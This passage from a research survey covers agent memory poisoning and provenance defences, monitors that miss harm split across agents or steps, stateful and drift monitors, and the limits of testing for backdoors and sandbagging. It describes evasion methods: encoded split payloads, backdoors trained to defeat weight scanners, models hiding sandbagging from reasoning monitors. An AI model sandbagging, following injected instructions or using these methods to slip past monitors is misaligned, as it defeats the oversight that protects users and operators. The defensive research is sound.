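| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Decision tree (CART) | Unusual writes, judged by features such as size and timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE detects changes to an agent's memory, instructions or settings, but it cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones. It flagged 95 per cent of attacks and 53 per cent of ordinary runs. The rate for ordinary runs was lower because in 28 of them the agent made no such changes, and AIDE flagged none of those. It flagged all 32 of the ordinary runs in which the agent did make changes.

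The decision tree did better on the attacks it could assess, so the harmful writes in this sample probably differed from ordinary ones in some measurable way. Relying on that difference would be risky because an attacker can often get the same effect with edits of very different sizes, as Chen and colleagues point out, and because the decision tree could not assess the other 32 attacks.

They also checked whether the operating system's records could trace a harmful write to its source. They compared 21 runs in which a model had written the attacker's content to its own files with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had written it. In 13 of the attack runs, the malicious content had come from a file, and the records linked the agent's reading of that file to the later write in 12 of them. The records showed the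 same kind of link in all 13 matching clean runs, because an agent that takes notes on a harmless document also reads a file and then writes one. In the other eight attack runs, the content came from a message or the network, so there was no source file to trace.

Backups gave the clearest benefit. Copies kept under a separate account restored the agent's files after all eight attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, but copies the agent could reach were lost if the attack also deleted backups. Someone still has to choose which copy to restore. In the office example, the note had been in memory for weeks before the report went out, so a copy from before the attack would also lack weeks of legitimate notes.

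### Recording where a note came from

Chen and colleagues recommend treating each update to an agent's state as a separate security decision, for instance by passing it through a trusted program. That program could also record where each note came from. The agent must not be able to alter this record, because a hijacked agent could relabel a stranger's note as the user's.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, designed a memory system that keeps records of this kind. Each note carries a digital signature from its writer and goes into a log in which later tampering is detectable. The system also records the note's "parents", the items that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Every item has a trust level from 0, for trusted sources such as the user, to 3, for external ones such as web pages. A new note c receives the level

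trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where w(p, c) is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly parent p influenced the note, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Higher numbers mean less trust, so a note inherits the level of the least trusted parent that clearly influenced it. If the agent later summarises that note in a new one, the rule applies again. An untrusted label therefore survives any number of rewritings, provided that every link in the chain exceeds τ. Before a sensitive action, such as sending mail, a gate checks the labels of the notes behind it and can refuse the action or ask the user.

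In the office example, the stranger's email and the note the assistant made from it both have level 3. The note the user dictated has level 0. When the assistant retrieves the address weeks later, the label differs between the two cases even if the wording of the notes is identical. An archive of incoming mail could not supply these labels, because connecting the message to the note requires knowing what was in the context when the assistant saved the note. That information comes from inside the agent, regardless of where the program that records it runs.

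Signatures alone would not be enough, because the assistant itself wrote the planted note, so the signature is genuine. Ouyang and Hou confirmed this by testing three attacks. Signatures stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer had added the note, while the full system stopped all three. The agent was scripted and the attacks were fixed, so the tests show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would work in practice.

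The trials of MemLineage with real models were small. In each trial, an outside document entered memory as a summary in one session, and the agent recalled the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini made the call in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with it. GPT-5.2 never made the call under any condition, so its trials don't show whether MemLineage works.

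These results depend on how well the system estimates influence. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1. This loses no connections among the recorded items, but if an assistant reads outside mail all day, the system might mark most of the assistant's own notes as untrusted. In a second method, another language model scores how much each earlier item, or parent, influenced a new note. Scores may fall as text passes through several summaries. In one scenario that Ouyang and Hou tested, the first link scored 0.9 and each later link scored 0.7 times the one before, so the fifth scored about 0.22. A threshold above that would lose the connection to the original source. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the system treats the note as trusted, so an attacker who could push the scores down would remove the warning label. Operators can reverse that default, but this produces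 more false alarms.

A note's origin also doesn't show whether using it is harmful. Suppose the auditor emails her address to the user, who tells the assistant to save it. The note then traces back to an outside email, just like the planted one, and a gate that checks only for outside sources would stop both reports. If the user instead dictates a wrong address, the note is fully trusted and the report goes to the wrong person. MemLineage can partly handle the auditor's case by asking the user or by applying rules about which sources may supply which details, such as the recipient of a payment.

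Ouyang and Hou tried such rules on six banking tasks containing injected instructions. The agent carried out the attack in one task without a defence and in none with MemLineage. When MemLineage could replace a suspicious payment detail with one from a trusted bill, the agent completed five of the six legitimate tasks, compared with two without a defence. The researchers took the trusted values from the benchmark's own answers, so a real deployment would need an equivalent source, such as the bank's invoice records.

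Finally, the record must cover every route into the model's context, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it. GPT-5.1 got around the missing recall tool by searching the documents again, and a gate that checked only the labels on notes would also miss that route. MemLineage assumes that attackers cannot read the signing keys or change the program that runs the agent. That assumption may fail on a personal machine where the agent can run commands under the same account that holds the keys. If a malicious skill wrote a note directly to memory, as in the tests by Pirch and colleagues, MemLineage would discard the note if it lacked a valid signature. But if the skill could use the agent's own key, it could sign the note, and MemLineage would not discard it.

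## What happens when harm is spread over many steps or many agents?

Harm can build up from actions that are each permitted. Suppose a company lets its assistant pay invoices of up to €1,000 without approval, but requires a manager to approve monthly totals above €5,000 to any one supplier. If the assistant pays one supplier €900 eight times in a month, the total is €7,200. A monitor that checks one payment at a time will correctly find each payment within the €1,000 limit, but it will miss that the total needed a manager's approval.

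A running total would catch the problem at the sixth payment, when the sum reaches €5,400. But if three agents split the payments three, three and two, their separate totals are €2,700, €2,700 and €1,800, and only a monitor that adds up the payments of all three finds the breach. These monitors could all sit at the same payment gateway, but they differ in how many of the payments they add together.

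### When every part looks ordinary

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* studies this pattern in teams of agents, where several agents each write one part of a harmful program and a final agent assembles and runs it. Let x₁, …, x_K be the parts, C(x₁, …, x_K) the assembled whole, v the monitor's view of a single part, and h a test that gives 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The paper calls an attack locally benign for the view v if

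h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every i, and h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1

In the payment example, each payment passes and the monthly sum fails. That alone doesn't hide the breach. If nearly all the company's other payments are under €200, a payment of €900 is permitted but unusual, and a monitor could flag it for that reason. The paper therefore adds a second, statistical condition. An attack is ε-locally indistinguishable if, at every position i,

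TV(P_ben,i, P_att,i) ≤ ε

where the two distributions describe what the monitor receives at that position in harmless and harmful runs, and TV is the total variation distance. The paper's proposition applies the earlier inequality to a single part: no rule that reads only one part can have a true positive rate more than ε above its false positive rate.

This limit does not apply to a monitor that looks at the parts together. Suppose the company normally pays each supplier €900 once a month, but in the month of the breach makes eight €900 payments to one of them. Each payment looks the same as in a normal month, so the distance is 0 for a monitor that checks payments one at a time. That supplier's monthly total rises from €900 to €7,200, so the distance is 1 for a monitor that adds the payments up.

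A monitor that checks each part separately and raises an alarm if any looks suspicious still doesn't examine the parts together. If each check has a false positive rate of 1 per cent and the errors are independent, 50 harmless messages have a 39.5 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The paper shows that, with K parts and a false positive rate of α for each check, this method catches an attack with probability at most K(α + ε). When ε is close to zero, the monitor can catch more of these attacks mainly by accepting more false alarms.

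### What each view detected

The experiments mostly used three parts and varied what the monitor received. In the table, the score is the probability that the monitor ranks a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the attacks blocked when the researchers set the monitor to flag about 5 per cent of harmless runs. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

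| View | Score | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A visible path from a data source to a sensitive action | 0.50 | 0 of 50 |
| One part at a time | 0.60 | 0 of 50 |
| All parts, with a marker that identifies them | 1.00 | – |
| All parts, without the marker | 0.87 | – |
| All parts, checked for program code but not decoded | – | 0 of 50 |
| All parts, after common decoders | 0.56 | 0 of 50 |
| All parts, after a language model's attempts at decoding | 0.52 | 6 of 50 |
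| All parts, read by a trained prompt-injection detector | – | 10 of 50 |
| All parts, decoded by the known method | 1.00 | 50 of 50 |

Splitting the program defeated the narrow monitors only when each part also read like ordinary text. The monitor that read one part at a time scored between 0.86 and 1.00 when the parts still contained visible clues, and about 0.60 when they did not. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, a trained detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that had only been split, and about 0.50 once each part looked harmless. The same detector also scored about 0.50 when given the parts pasted together. A monitor that tested whether the parts fitted together in some order scored 1.00.

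The paper didn't measure the distance between harmful and harmless parts, but a score of 0.60 suggests the distance was above zero. In a supplementary test with two, three or five parts, the monitor that read one part at a time scored 0.000. It therefore rated every attack less suspicious than every harmless run, and reversing its ranking would have separated the two perfectly.

The score of 0.87 shows that joined text can reveal an attack without a marker, but not that joining was necessary. In the same test, another monitor that read one part at a time but looked for program code scored 1.00, because each part contained readable code.

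The monitor blocked all 50 attacks only because the researchers gave it the encoding, which a real defender may not have. Without the encoding, the language model that tried to decode the parts in the joined record suspected hidden content in 38 of 50 attacks, but also in 17 of 50 harmless runs. Blocking every suspected run would stop about a third of ordinary work, which is too much for a company to accept.

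### Joining records at the boundary

A monitor can use more context without access to activations or hidden reasoning, most simply by keeping the history of one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful request into smaller, innocent-looking ones. In others, a tool returns an injected instruction. The table shows the share of attacks that Gemma 4 26B flagged when allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts.

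| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided requests | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, judged by the intent of its tasks | 95.6% | – |
| The whole conversation, judged by the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Seeing the history helped monitors detect divided requests. The dash marks a monitor that could not meet the limit, because even its strictest usable setting flagged 63 per cent of harmless transcripts. In the injection tests, the harmless transcripts contained the same malicious text as the harmful ones, but the agent refused to act on it. A monitor that judged the conversation's topic had trouble telling the two kinds of transcript apart, while one that judged the agent's action could use the refusal to distinguish them.

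Even a complete history of each conversation won't reveal an attack whose steps are divided between accounts. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a similar gap in approval screens, which may show each agent's tool calls separately but never the whole chain. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

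Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this joining while the agents are working. It scores each request on its own, then uses a numerical representation of the meaning of the agent's context to assign it to a cluster of similar contexts from other accounts. When a single request looks suspicious enough, or a cluster accumulates enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious contexts together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

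In the tests, a supervising agent divided security exercises among sub-agents in separate accounts. The monitor received the sub-agents' contexts but nothing from the supervisor, the only agent with the full objective. The monitor therefore had a partly inside view of each sub-agent but was outside the system carrying out the attack. Brown and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

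With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the joined monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks while refusing 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75 per cent at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the joined monitor caught 66 per cent and the separate monitor 55 per cent, at a false positive rate of about 1.5 per cent. Joining the records helped, but the separate monitor still caught more than half of the attacks, so they were not strictly indistinguishable from harmless conversations. The clustering also depends on related pieces resembling one another.

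### Gradual drift across a task

Harm can also develop within one agent's task without anyone planning the steps. An agent asked to fix one setting may go on to review the whole configuration, with a plausible reason for each step. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor called RGE that tries to detect such drift from the text of the task, the agent's actions and their results. RGE does not receive the agent's reasoning or any other internal state.

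Before the run, a language model lists what the finished task requires. At each step it sorts the latest action into fixed categories, and a formula turns these into three deviations between 0 and 1. They measure whether the agent has left the role the user gave it, the goal the user set, and the evidence available to it. A weighted sum of the three, with an extra amount when all of them are high, gives the deviation uₜ for the step. The monitor then updates a running score:

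sₜ = 0.85 sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

It raises an alarm when this score passes 0.65, and has further rules for sudden or persistent deviations. A constant deviation of 0.2 would trigger the alarm at the fifth step, and a constant deviation of 0.1 would trigger it at the twenty-third. If the deviation stays below 0.0975, the score levels off under the threshold. The formula can therefore detect drift too slight to notice in any one step, but it has to allow some drift, or it would flag every long task with small irregularities.

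He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 runs of desktop work, questions about company filings and queries to a clinical database. In 81 runs the agent drifted away from the task at a known step. In another 87, which they call "pseudo-consistent", each step fitted the task but the agent left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. The other 80 were harmless. With GPT-4o as the language model, RGE flagged the following:

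| Kind of work | Drifting runs | Pseudo-consistent runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | 22 of 24 | 30 of 31 | 0 of 24 |
| Company filings | 26 of 27 | 1 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Clinical queries | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, RGE also flagged 78 of the 81 drifting runs and 2 of the 80 harmless ones. This is good evidence that a boundary view can be enough to detect some gradual drift, but weaker evidence about long tasks, since the average run had only 7.9 steps. The researchers also constructed the drifting runs themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the recorded actions.

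Pseudo-consistent runs were much harder to detect outside desktop work. On a desktop, a finished task usually leaves a visible result. In one desktop run, the agent had turned the volume up to maximum by the fourth step but kept checking it, and the running score rose from near zero to 0.78 over the next two steps. In another run, the agent had fully answered a question about company filings after five steps. It then added two cross-checks that a careful analyst might also have made, and the score reached 0.64, just below the threshold.

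He and colleagues conclude that monitors with this view cannot reliably detect such cases when the environment doesn't show whether the task is finished. Their results suggest that the threshold was also partly responsible. When they made RGE with Qwen3.5-9B more sensitive, it detected the equivalent of 8 of 30 pseudo-consistent runs on the clinical queries, up from 3, and still flagged no harmless run. The record therefore contained some evidence, though most of these runs still went undetected.

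Nine measures that score one step at a time were also tested, on a separate set of 216 runs. The best scored 0.73, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 when a language model rated whole runs for role, goal and evidence. The comparison exaggerates the gap because every step of a drifting run was counted as harmful, including early steps that matched the harmless run. Even a perfect judge of single steps would have lost points.

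All of these results assume that the monitor receives a clean record of the agent's actions and their outcomes. He et al. acknowledge that real records may contain errors, arrive late or leave things out, and that other programs may change the environment while the agent works, but they leave these problems to future work. Many of today's harness logs would not meet this assumption, because they are incomplete or a malicious skill can rewrite them.

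### What a wider view costs

A monitor that joins records has to keep them for as long as an attack might last and find the related ones. Comparing every pair among 100,000 transcripts would take about five billion comparisons. Brown and colleagues avoid this by comparing each new request with summaries of clusters of related activity, and about 99 per cent of requests take hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor. But summaries lose information. Six people who spent two months attacking the monitor found that related activity could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed its review. The final version checks several clusters for each request.

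RGE needs no records from other accounts but reads more of each run. It used an average of 31,600 to 37,400 tokens per run, even though the runs were short.

Joining accounts also means that a harmless user's conversation may come up for review because it resembles somebody else's, so a user's privacy depends on more than their own requests. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as surveillance mechanisms and point out that they also affect users whose harmful requests are refused. With most monitoring models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request straight away and took no harmful action.

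A longer record also gives a monitor more opportunities to raise an alarm too soon. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completed the harm. On divided requests, the monitor that judged the agent's actions with full history flagged 94 per cent of attacks, but its first alarm fell inside the window in only 43 per cent. Most of the other first alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early alarm may still prevent harm, but whoever reviews it has less evidence. A language model chose the start of each window, so the exact share is uncertain.

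False alarms also add up when the monitor reads everybody's traffic. In a test stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent would mean refusing about 400 harmless ones.

Even a complete record is not enough if the monitor cannot identify the parts to combine or read them correctly. A payment monitor, for example, can add up the sums only if it can match two account names to the same supplier. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, a monitor that looked for program code without decoding the parts scored 0.09 when the harmless traffic included ordinary programming work, which means it usually ranked the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack. A monitor trained on the structure of harmless text scored 0.96 when the parts formed code, but 0.41 when they formed a harmful instruction in plain language.

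Sometimes the parts are combined where the monitor cannot see them. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the supervisor collected the sub-agents' results in its own database, so the monitor had to rely on clues in the separate pieces. If an attacker spread the pieces over several model providers, each provider would see fewer of them. In the payment example, if half the money goes through a second bank, each bank records €3,600 and neither total reaches the limit.

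## Can testing from outside reveal a backdoor or a hidden ability?

Suppose the office assistant's model has a backdoor that makes it send the monthly report to an attacker whenever an incoming email contains a certain phrase. Tests before deployment will miss the backdoor unless one of them happens to contain the phrase. Monitoring the assistant's outgoing mail after deployment doesn't require knowing the phrase, because the attacker must supply it to trigger the backdoor. If the company never sends reports to outsiders, the mail gateway can detect the first one that goes out, even if nobody knows why the assistant sent it.

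*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding a trigger and detecting the moment when the model acts on it. That moment can also be hard to detect, because a company that often sends reports to outsiders may not notice an extra one. If the response is unusual, a monitor may be able to detect it from the text alone. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's responses. In a small test on one backdoored model, it was right in 92.5 per cent of cases and raised no false alarms. Classifiers that use a model's internal features can also recognise triggered prompts. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), they did so almost perfectly for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

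A model might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately performing badly on a test of it, which researchers call sandbagging. The test would miss the ability, but a monitor might detect the model using it later.

### Rare triggers

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of test inputs, and the tests are independent, the chance that m tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵐ ≈ e^(−pm)

If a backdoor's trigger turns up in one random test in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once needs about three million tests, and must also recognise the response as wrong to detect the backdoor.

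In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves a general version of this limit for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If the evaluator draws test inputs at random and sees only the outputs, then for some such models its expected error in estimating the risk is at least a fixed multiple of (1 − p)ᵐ. Srivastava lists monitoring after deployment among the possible remedies.

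Monitoring has more chances than testing to catch a trigger, because a model usually receives far more inputs in use than in testing. If a trigger appears in one of every million requests, ten million requests will contain about ten triggers. A monitor that detects half of the triggered responses, independently of each other, has a 99.3 per cent chance of detecting at least one. But it would miss the first triggered response half the time, and a single response may be enough to cause the damage.

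Testers can improve their odds of finding a trigger by choosing inputs more likely to contain one, such as future dates or the names of well-known companies. If that raises the trigger's frequency to one test in a thousand, 100,000 tests are almost certain to include it. This works less well against a secret phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens, or pieces of text, in a small language model. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

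A tester may not need the exact trigger phrase to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Three or more of the tokens also often set it off in Llama 3.1 8B, but Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered. This helps a tester who has part of the phrase, but one who has none of it still faces a very large search.

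### What cryptography rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no practical search can find certain backdoors. They studied classifiers, which assign each input to one of two classes. In their example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications from a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter an application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

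Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs this assumption. If it holds, then for every training procedure, an attacker can produce backdoored models that no efficient tester with only query access can tell from honestly trained ones. Query access means the tester can submit inputs and read outputs, and efficient means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The tester may choose each input based on earlier answers, which makes it much more powerful than the random tests in the calculation above. The honest and backdoored classifiers differ on some inputs, but finding even one such input without the key is infeasible.

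In the second theorem, the tester also has the weights and the training data, but the theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained by a method called Random Fourier Features, which draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient tester can tell whether such a network has a backdoor. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a second type of one-hidden-layer network, under a different assumption.

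A tester with unlimited computing power could defeat both of these backdoors. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed that a class of deeper networks can contain backdoors that even such a tester cannot reliably detect. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input from n numbers to m, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. By the earlier inequality, this bound limits how well any detector can tell the two apart, regardless of its computing power.

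The backdoor in this result lets its holder take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output. Every network in the class contains such pairs, including the honest ones, but nobody can find them efficiently without the secret. Because the dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing that secret, even a complete inspection of the weights could not reliably reveal the backdoor.

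None of these theorems shows that the backdoors found in today's language models are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one earlier extension to language models, but it needs cryptographic machinery that is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain that machinery. The theorems also assume that the attacker can control the weights directly, or at least the random numbers used to generate them. Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to a model's training data. Khilar cites an argument that such attackers are more limited, because the model must be able to learn the trigger from examples. But if one-way functions exist, the theorems do imply that no efficient outside test can certify that an arbitrary classifier from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

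Monitoring the bank's classifier in use might not reveal the backdoor. The monitor would receive the altered application, which no tester could have found, but the alteration might be only a few digits in the requested amount. Checking separately whether the applicant can afford the loan would be more useful than searching for signs of the key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on a 1980s technique for correcting unreliable programs.

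Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, adding 100 to negative results, but gives wrong answers for some inputs that an attacker may know. A tester can find 17 + 25 without asking for that sum by picking a random number, such as 60. The tester asks the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and for 25 − 60, which is 65, then asks for 77 + 65, which gives 42. If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs, all three answers are right more than half the time. The tester can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result. Even an attacker who knows that the tester wants 17 + 25 can't predict which questions the program will receive.

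This works because the answer to one addition question is related to the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers come close to a linear function, to a polynomial, or to one of a family of functions that includes small decision trees. The procedure for the last group produces a complete clean model, while the procedures for the other two clean one answer at a time, which takes less computation. All of the procedures need only query access and assume nothing about the model that the defender can't check.

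They do need the assumption about the correct answers, and the same paper proves that no such method can work for every data distribution. Nobody has shown that the right response to an email follows a linear rule or a small decision tree, so the guarantees don't cover the office assistant.

Further training is a more familiar remedy, but it has no such guarantee. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, without changing its behaviour, so that standard gradient-based training leaves it exactly as it was. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and that one kind made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites later work in which a more specialised training method did better without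 being given the trigger, so removal is possible in some cases.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

When a backdoor comes from poisoned training data, the model tends to memorise the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use this to search for the trigger. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and tests whether any of them changes the model's internal behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. Signs of a trigger include the model processing the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt and its output becoming unusually predictable.

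The scanner works without prior information about the trigger or the backdoor's effect, and it doesn't train the model. It requires access to the model's files because it measures attention, the internal weighting that determines which parts of a text influence which others. A customer who can only send requests to a commercial model could not run the full scan.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises the results for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. These detection rates are far better than random testing could achieve. The false positive rate is less certain, since 13 clean models are too few to rule out a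 rate of one in five. This uncertainty matters for anyone scanning a public collection in which few models have backdoors.

Topic-based triggers may be harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The experiment tested searching for triggers in a model's unprompted output, not the whole Microsoft scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues also struggled to find triggers such as "the year is 2028". Even though they knew what the backdoor did and could study the model's internals, they recovered the trigger in toy examples but not in more realistic ones.

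Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted model the suspect was made from, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five harmless fine-tuned versions and picks the token that stands out most. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger".

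On two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, the top candidate was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. A detection test using the same kind of comparison flagged none of six clean models. However, Khilar also trained backdoors to evade the method. The strongest of these attacks reduced trigger recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor or making the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Full access to the weights therefore didn't protect against an attacker who knew which measurement the defender would use.

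It is unclear how well reading the weights works for large models. Khilar reports that TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, found that these methods work best on small models that can be compared with trusted versions, and much worse on large, complex ones. In one line of work, the score for telling poisoned models from clean ones fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

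### Exact imitation

A concealed ability can be harder to test for than a backdoor because the model's poor answers may look like honest mistakes. Mahran's partition theory, which earlier explained why a monitor cannot separate inputs that look the same to it, has a consequence for this case. Let βB(s) be a strong model's reply to input s, and βC(s) the reply of a weaker model. If

βB(s) = βC(s) for every input s

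then no test of behaviour can tell the two models apart. Every question gets the same reply from both, so the tester's next question is also the same, and so on to the end of the test. Harder questions don't help, and neither does a more perceptive tester.

Mahran shows that the strong model can, in principle, imitate the weak one exactly if it can distinguish every pair of inputs that the weak one distinguishes. This is not easy, because the strong model has to predict the weak one's answer to every input, including its mistakes.

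The result also requires that neither model carries memory from one test to the next. Each reply must depend only on the current input and, if the model samples its replies, the random numbers used in sampling. An office assistant with persistent notes doesn't meet this condition unless the tester resets it before each test. Mahran's theory doesn't cover systems with memory. Memory might help a model imitate the weaker one consistently, or it might lead to a series of replies that the weaker model would never give.

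If a model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, a tester can detect the imitation only with an input where the two models' replies look different to the tester. Such an input shows that the model isn't an exact copy of the weaker one, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything, because some other model that is honest might give the same reply. To identify concealment, the tester needs some idea of how honest models behave. Without it, a detector that treats poor performance as a sign of concealment will mostly flag weak models that aren't hiding anything.

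Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but, unless the model cooperates, can't show that it lacks one. This limit applies while the model is imitating a weaker one. If it later solves a problem that the weaker model could not have, a monitor that sees the solution has evidence of the hidden ability that the tests could not provide.

### How well do tests find concealed abilities?

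Real models learn from examples or instructions to conceal their abilities, so they usually imitate a weaker model imperfectly. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 used password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Mahran reports that fine-tuning on a few good answers often recovered the full ability. Prompting alone was sometimes enough on multiple-choice questions, so those models had not imitated a weaker one exactly.

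*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find hidden abilities in models when an opponent tried to conceal them. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, scoring at least ten percentage points lower on one or more tests unless they received a password. The other three had no hidden ability but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

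In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running classifiers on the models' activations. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. The prompts and transcripts were particularly misleading. Sandbagging was hardest to detect from outside when the red team had trained a model on the outputs of an actual weaker model, which is the practical version of Mahran's exact imitation. In an earlier trial with simpler models, methods that used only inputs and outputs mostly worked, but they also missed one sandbagging model.

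In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

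This makes training more useful for measuring what a model can do than for showing that it is hiding an ability. A tester who is only checking for a dangerous ability can train the model first and measure the result. This requires training access and may not work for models unlike those in the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons. Their study used ten models and one blue team across both games, so it doesn't give general detection or false positive rates.

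Adding random noise to a model's weights is another way to disrupt concealment. Mahran reviews experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025), who found that noise gradually lowered the scores of models working at full ability. When they instructed models to underperform, noise raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. It also raised the scores of two password-locked models when the password was missing, but had little effect when it was present. These findings don't contradict the result about exact imitation, which concerns a fixed model, because noise changes the model. The method requires write access to the weights, and Tice and colleagues caution that it may be less effective on harder tasks, where noise could destroy the ability along with the concealment.

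A tester who can't change the model may still learn something from its reasoning text. Mahran also reviews experiments in which Li and colleagues (2025) told models to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor wrongly approved 2 to 6 per cent of the attempts that lowered the score when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16 to 36 per cent when they did. Most of the models that tried to hide their sandbagging also became worse at underperforming, possibly because the two goals interfered.

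## Can a monitor tell what influenced an action or what secret an output carries?

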